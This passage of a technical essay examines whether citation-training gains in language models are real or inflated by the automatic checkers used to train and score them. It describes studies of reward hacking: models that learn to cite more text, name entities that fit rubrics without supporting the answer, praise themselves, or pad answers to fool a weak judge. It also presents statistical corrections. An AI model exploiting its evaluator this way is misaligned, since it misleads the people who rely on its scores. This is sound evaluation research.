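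Matching rankings also rule out only errors large enough to change the order. On ASQA, TRUE scored the larger self-reasoning model's citation recall at 72.3%. It scored Self-RAG, a model trained to critique its own output, at 71.3%, GPT-4 at 68.5% and Vicuna-13B at 50.2%. If TRUE overstated the self-reasoning model's recall by four points and scored the others correctly, that model's real recall would be slightly below GPT-4's but still far above Vicuna's. Agreement on the order of systems 20 points apart is therefore weak evidence against inflation of a few points.

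Rankings can agree perfectly even when individual judgments differ. Dietz and colleagues cite a study by Mehri and Eskenazi in which automatic metrics could rank conversational systems exactly as people did, although their correlations with people's individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. A checker can therefore rank systems as people do and still reward many bad sentences in training.

A cleaner test would compare the model with a version trained on unfiltered data. Xia and colleagues trained such a version on 2,000 random examples from GPT-4's output. Its accuracy was three to four points lower on two sets of short questions and a fact-checking set, so the filters helped. But they published the comparison only for those three sets, not for citation scores on ASQA, and they removed the check for correct answers along with the citation check.

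In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answers that the film *Catch Me If You Can* was made in 2002. Its longer answer adds that filming started in April 2002, but cites a passage that gives the date as 7 February. In its reasoning, the model also takes a release date from a passage about a different film, released in 1989. Xia and colleagues present the example as a success, but a careful annotator should reject the sentence about April, even though its other details may all come from the source.

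### When a system uses its evaluator to rank

Dietz and colleagues tested what happens to rankings when systems start using the evaluator that scores them. Their experiment concerns search results, not citations, but it compares human and automatic judgments before and after the change. They took systems submitted to a 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering questions using retrieved documents. The track used Umbrela, which prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. They reordered each system's results by Umbrela's grades, then compared the new lists using grades from both Umbrela and human assessors.

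Their measure, NDCG, is highest when the most relevant documents come first. In its simplest form, a list with relevance grade gᵢ at position i receives

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

and NDCG divides this by the DCG of the best possible list. Suppose Umbrela gives document A a grade of 3 and document B a grade of 1, while a human assessor gives them 1 and 3. Umbrela puts A first. By its own grades, the list has a DCG of 3 + 1/1.585 = 3.63, which is the maximum, so NDCG is 1. By the human grades, DCG is 1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89, and NDCG is 0.80. A list that Umbrela has sorted will always look well sorted to Umbrela, and the main thing that can still lower its score is a relevant document that the system failed to retrieve.

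Reranking with Umbrela improved the results according to the human assessors, so Umbrela is useful as part of a search system. But its grades had become a poor measure of the systems that used it. Twelve of those systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 by the assessors' grades. Some of that gap may have existed before reranking, since Umbrela and the assessors may grade differently in general.

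The effect on the ranking is clearer because the original systems provide a baseline. After reranking, Umbrela's ranking and the assessors' ranking differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. If there were no ties, this means Kendall's tau fell from above 0.82 to 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement between two rankings and 0 is no relationship. So a technique can improve systems while making the evaluator less accurate at identifying which one benefited most.

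Every system in this experiment used the evaluator. Published citation results usually mix systems that trained on TRUE with systems that did not, so any inflation can also favour some systems over others.

### Reading a finished model's errors

Smaller inspections can reveal what kinds of mistakes a trained model makes, even when they can't measure its gain. Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from their final fine-grained rewards model, ten from each of ALCE's question sets. Their percentages match a total of 19 citation errors:

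- In ten, the model distorted facts from a single passage.
- In two, it combined several passages wrongly.
- In six, it cited passages that were irrelevant to the answer.
- In one, it took a fact from one passage and cited another.

One of these errors raises the same problem as the Pierre Curie example. Asked which Purdue University football players are in the professional Hall of Fame, the model writes that 34 Purdue players have received all-star recognition. It then writes that four "of these players" are in the Hall of Fame. The passage it cites mentions four Purdue players in the Hall, but not whether they are among the 34. A checker that is given only the second sentence and its passage would probably accept it.

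In another answer, about spin in quantum mechanics, the model writes that an electron can be in a spin-up or spin-down state and cites two passages. None of the five passages it had retrieved mentions spin states. The claim apparently came from the model's original training, and the model attached citations on the same subject. Citing this way would inflate a circular score if TRUE accepted such citations. The error analysis doesn't give TRUE's verdicts on the 19 errors, so it can't show whether TRUE did.

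It also gives no figures for the model before training, so readers can't tell whether any type of error became more or less common. The only comparison is an informal remark by Huang and colleagues that the answers stay closer to the wording of their sources after training. That could mean that the sources support more of the claims, because copying leaves less room for distortion, or only that TRUE wrongly rejects fewer claims.

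Thirty answers would be a small sample even if the annotation included TRUE's verdicts and a baseline. With three sentences per answer, an estimate of TRUE's bias on one system would have a standard error of about four points, as large as the excess on ASQA recall in the best-of-four study. START's human annotation also covers 30 answers.

The inspection of APO, another system trained with preference pairs, has a different weakness. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, used one model's verdicts to build the pairs and TRUE to score the results. They then collected 50 ASQA samples in which TRUE had found errors, and sorted the errors by hand:

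| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 48.4% |
| Faulty citation | 26.4% |
| Omitted information | 18.7% |
| Facts from several sources wrongly combined | 6.5% |

The reviewers saw only answers in which TRUE had rejected at least one sentence. If APO had learned to write unsupported sentences that TRUE accepts, the answers where it did so most successfully were the least likely to be in the sample. The table therefore describes the errors that TRUE detects, and it would look much the same whether the rest of the score was accurate or inflated.

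A sample of rejected answers could still reveal the opposite mistake, a false alarm, where TRUE rejects a well-supported sentence. APO's citation recall on ASQA was 72.8%, so TRUE rejected about 27% of its sentences. At the error rates TRUE showed in ALCE's human evaluation, more than a third of those rejections would be wrong. Yet the four error types in the table add up to 100%, and none of them covers false alarms. TRUE may have been unusually accurate on these answers, or the reviewers may have left false alarms out of the table. The rubber-stamp effect may also have led the reviewers to accept TRUE's verdict and look only for an explanation.

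Li and colleagues mention one case where human evaluation and TRUE seemed to disagree. They trained a version of APO without examples of wrongly combined sources, and its citation F1 under TRUE was the same as the full system's, 71.2%. They write that including these examples did improve the answers under human evaluation. If so, the TRUE score failed to reflect a real gain. But their table of errors covers only the full system, so there are no human figures comparing the two versions.

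### Testing the judge before reinforcement learning

A team can also have people test the checker itself. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chaining the Evidence* for CaRR, a reward for agents that search the web over many steps. Each training question requires a chain of facts. One might ask where the director of a prize-winning film was born. A language model breaks each question into short statements called rubrics, which here would be "this film won the prize," "this person directed it" and "this person was born in this town." A judge model, DeepSeek-v3.2, checks whether the agent names the film, person and town, whether the cited web pages support each statement, and whether the supported statements link up to the final answer.

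The agent's reward for one attempt is

R = 0.7·A + 0.3·A·C

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and C is the share of rubrics that pass all three checks, divided by the highest share among the attempts at the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent cites its sources. This limits what an agent can gain by deceiving the judge, but among correct answers the judge's verdicts still decide which attempts earn more.

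To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed its decisions on ten search records from the larger of their two models. The judge was right on 125 of 128 named entities (97.7%) and 156 of 164 rubrics (95.1%). Both error rates are much lower than TRUE's 15%, but the material is different, and people who review a judge's existing decisions may be inclined to agree with them.

All ten records came from the model before reinforcement learning, so they give an idea of b₀, but b₁ could be quite different. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the eight mistakes were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. On a set of questions that all the agents could solve, the untrained agent had support for about 61% of its rubrics. If that share held in the reviewed sample, the judge's false acceptance rate would be about 11% if all eight mistakes were false acceptances,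 and zero if all were false rejections.

The improvement in citations is small enough for this to matter. The table shows per-question averages for the questions that all the agents could solve. There were 10.1 rubrics per question on average.

| Agent | Web pages cited | Rubrics supported | Supported and linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
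| Rewarded for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Rewarded with CaRR as well | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

CaRR raised the number of supported rubrics by 0.4, or four percentage points. If the judge also made these counts, a ten-point rise in its false acceptance rate would be enough to produce that gain with no real improvement. The gain in rubrics that also link to the answer was larger, at seven points. The agent also improved at its main task. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, rose from 20.5% to 24.8%, according to a different model that compared its answers with the known ones. More accurate answers make it more plausible that the agent found better evidence, but they don't test the citations.

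There is also direct evidence that reinforcement learning taught agents new ways to satisfy the judge. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check that statements link up, the agents learned to name people and things that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the final answer. The smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp was then 15.1%, compared with 17.5% under the full reward. The team also limited the judge to reading 20 pages because agents might cite huge numbers of pages to improve their chances. Ten records from before that training would contain few, if any, examples of habits that agents pick up by pursuing the reward, so the judge's 95.1% accuracy is little evidence of how well it would catch them.

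## What scoring with a held-out checker shows

A second automatic checker costs far less than human annotators and can score every answer a system writes, before and after training. Two citation systems, APO and SelfCite, used one model for the training signal and another for the published scores, and both improved. More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning on medical and science questions, where researchers scored the same models with two or more judges throughout training.

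### APO: a critic for training, TRUE for scoring

Li and colleagues first tuned Llama-2-13B on 6,330 existing answers with citations, then trained it on 95,263 preference pairs. The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG acted as a critic, labelling whether each passage was relevant to the question and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The tuned model then wrote better and worse versions of each sentence. It wrote the better versions from passages the critic had accepted as support, and the worse ones either from irrelevant passages or by following an instruction to make a particular mistake, such as ignoring the evidence or mixing up two sources.

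So the critic chose the evidence but didn't decide which of the two sentences was better. If it accepted a passage that didn't support the original sentence, the model still wrote a new sentence from that passage, and the new sentence could still be faithful to the passage. APO had less opportunity to learn its critic's errors than START had to learn TRUE's, because START rewarded the sentences that TRUE had accepted.

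TRUE scored the results:

| Question set | Citation F1 before preference training | Citation F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.4 | 39.6 |
| ELI5 | 18.2 | 25.2 |

The two checkers are reasonably independent. The critic is a Llama model that reads the question and one passage at a time, while TRUE is a T5 model that reads all the cited passages together, without the question. They could still share errors, such as accepting a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, and the paper doesn't measure how often they do.

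APO also outscored AGREE on ASQA, 71.2 to 65.4. AGREE uses the same base model but was trained on TRUE's verdicts. APO's training pairs included questions from ASQA's training set, but it still scored 69.4 without them. If training on TRUE's verdicts greatly inflated scores, AGREE should have had an advantage. The two methods differ too much for the comparison to rule out smaller inflation.

Some of APO's gain may come from a rule applied after the trained model has written its answer, which gives any sentence without a citation the citations of the next sentence that has one. ALCE scores uncited sentences as zero, so the rule can raise recall but never lower it. The paper describes the rule only for the final model. If the baseline was scored without it, part of the gain does not come from training.

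The gain also depended on the form of the sources. On ASQA, APO's F1 was 15 points above that of a prompted Llama-2-13B chat model when both read full passages. The lead shrank to less than three points with summaries and disappeared with short snippets.

A held-out checker can't detect whether answers have become less useful in other ways. In one variant, Li and colleagues trained only on the better sentence of each pair. Citation F1 on ELI5 rose to 32.5, compared with 25.2 for the full system, but the share of reference claims the answers covered fell from 13.0% to 10.6%. On ASQA, the share of correct short answers fell from 36.6% to 29.0%.

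### SelfCite: a reward without a checker

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used no attribution checker in training. The reward comes from the model that writes the citations. Let C be the source document, s a sentence of the answer, and E the source sentences that s cites. Then

reward(E) = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E)

where p is the probability that the model gives to writing s. The first term is high if the cited text alone is enough for the model to write the sentence. The second is low if the model would be unlikely to write it without that text. Suppose the log-probability of a sentence is −22 with only the cited text and −35 with everything else. The reward is 13. If an irrelevant citation gives −36 and −20, the reward is −16.

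This measures which text the model relied on, not whether the text supports the sentence. In the earlier blood-pressure drug example, the sentence without the hedge depends heavily on its source, so the citation would earn a high reward even though a careful reader would reject it.

But the training method is unlikely to teach the model to write such sentences. For each sentence, Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then formed preference pairs from answers that differ only in their citations, so a hedge missing from one answer is also missing from the other, and dropping it can't make either answer preferred.

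GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward, scored the citations on LongBench-Cite, a set of five question-answering and summarization tasks with long documents. The starting model, LongCite-8B, had learned to cite from data made with GLM-4, a different company's model.

| Version | Average citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B before training | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations, no training | 77.5 | 93.4 |
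| After preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| After training, with best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The conference summary of *SelfCite* reports an improvement of "up to five points". Training alone accounts for 4.1 points, and the other 1.2 come from choosing among ten citations when the model answers. Because SelfCite uses its own reward to make that choice, the combined gain is no more circular than the gain from training alone.

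GPT-4o may have influenced the published model in a less direct way. Chuang and colleagues tried several amounts of training data and used GPT-4o's scores on HotpotQA, one of the five test sets, to compare them:

| Training examples | HotpotQA citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

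The published model used 2,000 examples. If the team picked that number because of this test, GPT-4o's scores influenced the choice of model, and GPT-4o is no longer strictly a held-out checker. HotpotQA gained the most of the five sets, 7.4 points, while the other four averaged 3.4. It also had the lowest starting score, so it had the most room to improve.

In the table, F1 rises and then falls as training continues, much like reward overoptimization. Citations more than doubled in length, and almost all of the gain had disappeared by 8,000 examples. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to biases in the preference data. The score kept improving when they generated new preference pairs from the updated model in each of three rounds.

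The highest-reward citation was usually a little longer than the original, so the researchers expected long citations to be a problem. To stop the model from learning length alone, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers. Without this step, recall on HotpotQA rose from 60.8 to 64.4 but precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9, which left F1 below that of the untrained model. GPT-4o's scores therefore revealed a shortcut that came from the training data, and it is reasonable to think they would have revealed others of that kind.

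SelfCite is the best evidence from citation systems that training can produce a gain without using the scoring checker. The gain is modest, though, and the model could already cite well before that training.

### One citation system under two scorers

The choice of scorer can change how LongCite-8B compares with GPT-4o. On LongBench-Cite, LongCite-8B scored 72.0 and GPT-4o scored 65.6. Xu and colleagues describe the scorer used there, LQAC, as a version of ALCE's method that gives credit for partial support and uses GPT-4o as its entailment model. When they used their own checker on different questions, GPT-4o scored far higher than LongCite, largely because their checker treats sentences without citations differently.

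Chuang and colleagues report SelfCite's gain, from 73.8 to 77.9, only under the LQAC rules, and a scorer with other rules could give a different figure. The choice of rules affects this change within one system less than it would affect a comparison between different systems, because SelfCite and LongCite probably leave similar sentences uncited.

Another approach keeps the checker and changes the text it reads. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that shorten retrieved passages before a model writes from them. It scores each citation twice, once against the shortened text the model was given and once against the original source. If the shortening step has dropped a hedge, a cited sentence can pass the first check and fail the second, which the paper calls "attribution laundering".

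When shortened text has no recorded origin, an entailment model searches the sources for passages that support the text, then scores the citation. The paper acknowledges that using the same model for both steps risks circularity. It also notes that a gap between the two scores could come from the checker's errors as well as from missing evidence.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

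*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses two checkers to score each model before and after training, which neither earlier comparison does. The models answer medical and science questions without citing sources, but as in citation training, a language model supplies the reward by making many small yes-or-no decisions.

Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. For a question about a sprained ankle, one criterion might be "advises seeing a doctor if the patient cannot put weight on the foot". The training judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion k, which gives gₖ = 1 or 0. With weights wₖ, the reward is

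R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with the same settings. In both medicine and science, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers with the same rubrics and instructions but took no part in training.

Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge now accepted and had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. Write N = 1 for a new credit and J = 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously, with both 0 otherwise:

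exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

If the judge newly accepts 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 16 of them, the rate is 40%. The results on 300 test questions per field were:

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
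| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores stayed close together. Larger models had the same problem with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

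The rise in the exploitation rate is easier to interpret than its level. The model writes new answers at every checkpoint, so some criteria pass for the first time by chance, and judge errors are common among these passes. Part of the 39% would appear even if training had no effect. The rate could also rise because the model has run out of criteria it can really learn to meet. But chance affects the strong-judge runs too, and their rate showed no upward trend, so most of the rise is more likely due to exploitation of the weak judge.

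The exploitation rate leaves out criteria that the model met earlier and has since lost, so it also doesn't measure the share of the total gain that is false. A separate test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives a better idea of the overall effect. GPT-4.1 graded the models' answers to 1,000 of these conversations. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, rose from about 0.23 to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps. By step 450 it had fallen to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain but remaining well above its starting point. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini both come from OpenAI and may share errors, but shared errors would tend to hide the decline in the GPT-4o-mini-trained model, so they are unlikely to explain it.

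### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of language models, which can share errors too. Goo and colleagues argue that a jury of citation checkers doesn't solve the problem of disagreement, because averaging their thresholds doesn't connect the result to the truth.

Mahmoud and colleagues partly answer this with about 3,200 expert labels in each field, on answers by GPT-4 models. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" labels. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the panel's unanimous verdict scored about 80. GPT-OSS-120B, which the panel was meant to check, also scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

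The two judges differed by four to six points on ordinary answers, but during training GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits. A developer who compared them only on ordinary answers might have thought the cheaper one was good enough.

The paper calls its exploitation rates a lower bound because all three models on the panel must reject a criterion before it counts as a wrong credit. The rates are a lower bound compared with a majority vote, but they may not be compared with expert judgment, since experts could accept some criteria that all three models reject. Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

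The paper also uses a second signal that doesn't require an outside judge. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns what the rubrics reward. The signal's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge both stopped improving at about the same time. The method requires a separate rubric for each question, which citation training doesn't have.

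### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel models to compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

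About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained models therefore wrote longer answers with more claims and more mistakes. Three frontier judges applying the rubrics could not detect this, because the fault was in the rubrics' criteria.

### When two judges' scores move apart

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on questions from benchmarks outside the training data. It trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers every 20 steps. This isn't a fully independent replication, because the lead author and several others work at Scale AI, as do Mahmoud and colleagues, and both teams used GPT-4o-mini as the cheap judge.

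In medicine, the largest model's scores from both judges rose at first. Its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell from its peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't produce this pattern. If a judge always scores 20 points too high, its whole curve moves up by 20 points but still rises and falls with quality. Similarly, if a checker's true and false acceptance rates stay fixed, real improvement is the only one of the three parts of a measured gain that remains. The score then moves in the same direction as real quality, as long as the checker accepts supported sentences more often than unsupported ones. Two such checkers with different fixed rates can show gains of different sizes, but if one score rises while the other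 falls, at least one checker's error rates must have changed.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument can't establish which judge changed. Claude might have become stricter as the answers became more repetitive, so they also looked at individual criteria and the answers themselves. At step 600 in science, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 43.4% of all the criteria they graded, while the reverse happened for 0.1%. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. These observations make a real decline in quality more likely than a change in Claude's standards.

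The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes randomly selected criteria from the reward at each training step, so that a shortcut aimed at one criterion isn't rewarded every time. Removing about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Dropout reduced the decline after the peak but didn't prevent it.

The ResearchQA benchmark used for science has some criteria labelled "citation". When Claude graded the answers, the models passed less than 1% of these criteria with or without dropout, so they are no help in judging dropout's effect.

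### A known error that an outside judge missed

In these experiments, researchers had to infer the judge's errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing or self-praise. They could then track the score with and without the bonus.

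The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It never did in the other two, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance. So an error in a judge does harm only if the model comes across it during training.

The model was quickest to find features that already appeared in good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting favoured words at step 116 but self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was clearly less common in successful answers.

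A held-out judge can also fail to detect damage. The model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, and the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge's preferences are similar to the planted ones. The difference on Arena-Hard is small and could be chance, but a researcher who used only that test would have seen no sign of damage.

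### What applies to citation training

The types of error carry over well. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits, and each main type has a close equivalent in citation checking:

| Error by the training judge | Share | Equivalent in citation checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some | 36.0% | The source supports half of the sentence |
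| Credits something the answer leaves out or only implies | 34.6% | The checker reads a firm claim into a hedged source |
| Accepts a related idea or a match of topic | 29.4% | The source is on the right subject but lacks the claim |

The proportions were nearly the same for the weak and the strong judge, which suggests that a stronger citation checker would make fewer errors, but of the same kinds. Checkers from different companies could then still share many errors. The findings on planted errors are another reason to worry about the third type. Well-supported sentences nearly always cite a source on the right subject, so a model in training should easily learn that on-topic citations pass.

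It is harder to tell whether TRUE behaves more like the weak judge or the strong one. In ALCE's human evaluation, TRUE's labels matched the annotators' on 85% of sentences, close to GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement with the panel in medicine. But human labels are harder to match, since even the frontier models reached a macro-F1 of only about 80 against the experts. TRUE's macro-F1, calculated from ALCE's figures, is about 85, though checking one sentence against a passage may be easier than grading a medical answer.

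The amount of training differs greatly between systems. Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote about a million answers during training, with 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical questions in each of five passes through the data. The fine-grained rewards system used about 48,000 answers in each of its two stages. In the rubric experiments, the held-out scores rose for about the first 200 steps, during which the medical model wrote more than 400,000 answers. The older citation systems probably stopped while most of their improvement was still real. But 39% of new credits in medicine were already wrong at the first checkpoint, and newer agents that train for longer have more time to reach the later phase.

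A more basic difference is which text the model controls. A rubric judge checks whether the model's answer meets a fixed criterion, so the model can gain by writing more. A citation checker tests whether a fixed source supports each sentence the model writes. The model can't add to the source, and every extra sentence also needs support, so the extreme growth in answer length seen in the rubric experiments is unlikely under ALCE's rules.

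A citation system chooses how much source text the checker reads, and it can score higher by citing more. In one SelfCite test, always picking the candidate citation with the most text raised recall on HotpotQA from 60.8 to 66.5 and lowered precision from 77.9 to 73.6. In citation training, more or longer citations are therefore a more useful warning sign than longer answers.

SelfCite, APO and the successful medical runs, whose gains survived a change of judge, each had some protection against the training judge's errors. SelfCite kept the sentences fixed while it improved the citations, APO's critic never chose between the two sentences in a pair, and the medical runs used an accurate judge. In the earlier study of how-to instructions, every gain also survived under outside judges, though most shrank. START and AGREE had neither of the first two protections, because they used TRUE's verdicts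 to choose which of the model's own sentences to reward. Their gains may still be mostly real, but the results from SelfCite and APO can't establish that.

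## How to estimate the real gain

To separate the real gain from the measured one, researchers can add a held-out checker and human labels to the usual comparison of a model before and after training. Human labels on a random sample of sentences from both models would be enough to estimate the real gain, but researchers need fewer of them if they also use the held-out checker.

### A study with two checkers

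The study has five steps:

1. Before training starts, choose a held-out checker and keep it out of data filtering, rewards, answer selection and the choice of checkpoint.
2. Have the starting model and the trained model answer the same new questions.
3. Score every answer with both checkers.
4. Draw a random sample of sentences from each model, with extra weight on those where the checkers disagree, and have people judge whether the citations support them.
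5. Estimate real support for each model, and compare the change with the gain according to each checker.

The held-out checker should differ as much as possible from the training checker. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of language models for evaluation, or taking a majority vote among several and leaving out any related to the system. They warn that some bias may remain even then. Holding out a checker also rules out using its scores for small decisions, such as choosing among five checkpoints.

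Annotators should see the question, the answer up to the sentence they are judging, and the cited passages, so that they can tell what pronouns like "he" refer to. They shouldn't see which model wrote the sentence or what either checker decided. They can skip sentences without a citation, because ALCE's rules already count them as unsupported.

The extra weight on disagreements makes the labels more informative. In the earlier best-of-four example, real support rose from 60% to 84.6%. The selected sentences would divide like this if the held-out checker's errors were independent:

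| Verdicts | Share of sentences | Real support in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers accept | 74.0% | 96.4% |
| Only one accepts | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| Both reject | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Labeling another sentence in the first group adds little information, because nearly every sentence there is supported. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise if each group gets labels in proportion to W·√(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of all sentences and p is the fraction of its sentences that are really supported. Researchers can estimate p from a small pilot sample. Here the disagreements would get 46% of the labels, although they make up 24% of the sentences.

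The final estimate has to correct for this imbalance by multiplying each group's support by W and adding the results. A simple average of the labels would give about 76% support instead of 84.6%. The group that both checkers accept should still get about half of the labels, because it contains the unsupported sentences that both checkers miss.

A second training run with the checkers' roles exchanged would show whether each checker favours the model it trained. Write G(A, B) for the gain of a model trained with checker A and scored with checker B. The average advantage that a checker gives its own model is

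[G(A, A) + G(B, B) − G(A, B) − G(B, A)] / 2

If A is a better teacher, G(A, A) and G(A, B) rise together and the effect cancels out. It also cancels out if one checker reports larger gains for every model. The fine-grained rewards study lacked this comparison. The formula still doesn't detect errors that both checkers share, so a study that uses it also needs human labels.

### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

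Solving the earlier formula for a checker's score, s = q·t + (1 − q)·f, for real support gives

q = (s − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges, with t and f estimated from human-labelled answers.

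In the best-of-four example, the checker starts with t = 0.85 and f = 0.20, and its score before selection is 59%. The formula then gives (0.59 − 0.20) / 0.65 = 60%, which is correct. After selection the score is 97.2%, or 97.17% before rounding, and the same rates give

(0.9717 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 118.7%

No system can have more than 100% support. The old rates no longer work because the checker now accepts 99.27% of the supported sentences and 85.66% of the unsupported ones. With these new rates the formula gives the correct 84.6%, but it now divides by a t − f of only 0.136, which multiplies any error in the score by about seven. Even rounding the two rates to 99% and 86% changes the answer to about 86%.

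Old rates can also produce a plausible but wrong answer. If a held-out checker copies a quarter of the training checker's verdicts, it scores the selected sentences at 80.5%. Applying the old rates to that score gives an estimate of 93.1% support, which is 8.5 points too high. Only new labels on the trained model's sentences would expose the error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger error of this kind when comparing two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected scores put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

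On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in t − f between the two models. Using the same rates for both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one of the judges, when the models were almost level. A team therefore can't justify reusing old rates just because a test found no significant change in them. Fiedler compared two unrelated models rather than one model before and after training, but training on a checker's verdicts gives the checker's error rates an additional reason to change.

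### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that avoids dividing by t − f. Let φ be the checker's verdict on a sentence and h the human label, each 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The checker scores N sentences that nobody labels, and n further sentences get both a verdict and a label. The estimate of real support is

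q̂ = (1/N) Σ φᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − φⱼ)

The first sum runs over the N unlabelled sentences and gives the checker's score. The second runs over the n labelled sentences and corrects the checker's average error.

Suppose the checker passes 75% of 10,000 sentences. In a random sample of another 500, annotators find 83% supported and the checker passes 74%. The checker's score is nine points too low on this sample, so the estimated share of supported sentences is 75 + 9 = 84%.

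The method needs no assumption about the checker's accuracy, because inaccurate predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. Even the checker used in training can be used, provided that the labelled sentences are a random sample of the trained model's output. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that the predictions must also come from a model built independently of the data in the estimate. A team that uses human labels to improve its checker's instructions therefore needs separate labels for the final estimate.

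A poor checker can make the basic estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight λ. In the form that Fiedler uses, the estimate is

q̂ = (average human label) + λ · (checker's score on unlabelled sentences − its score on labelled ones)

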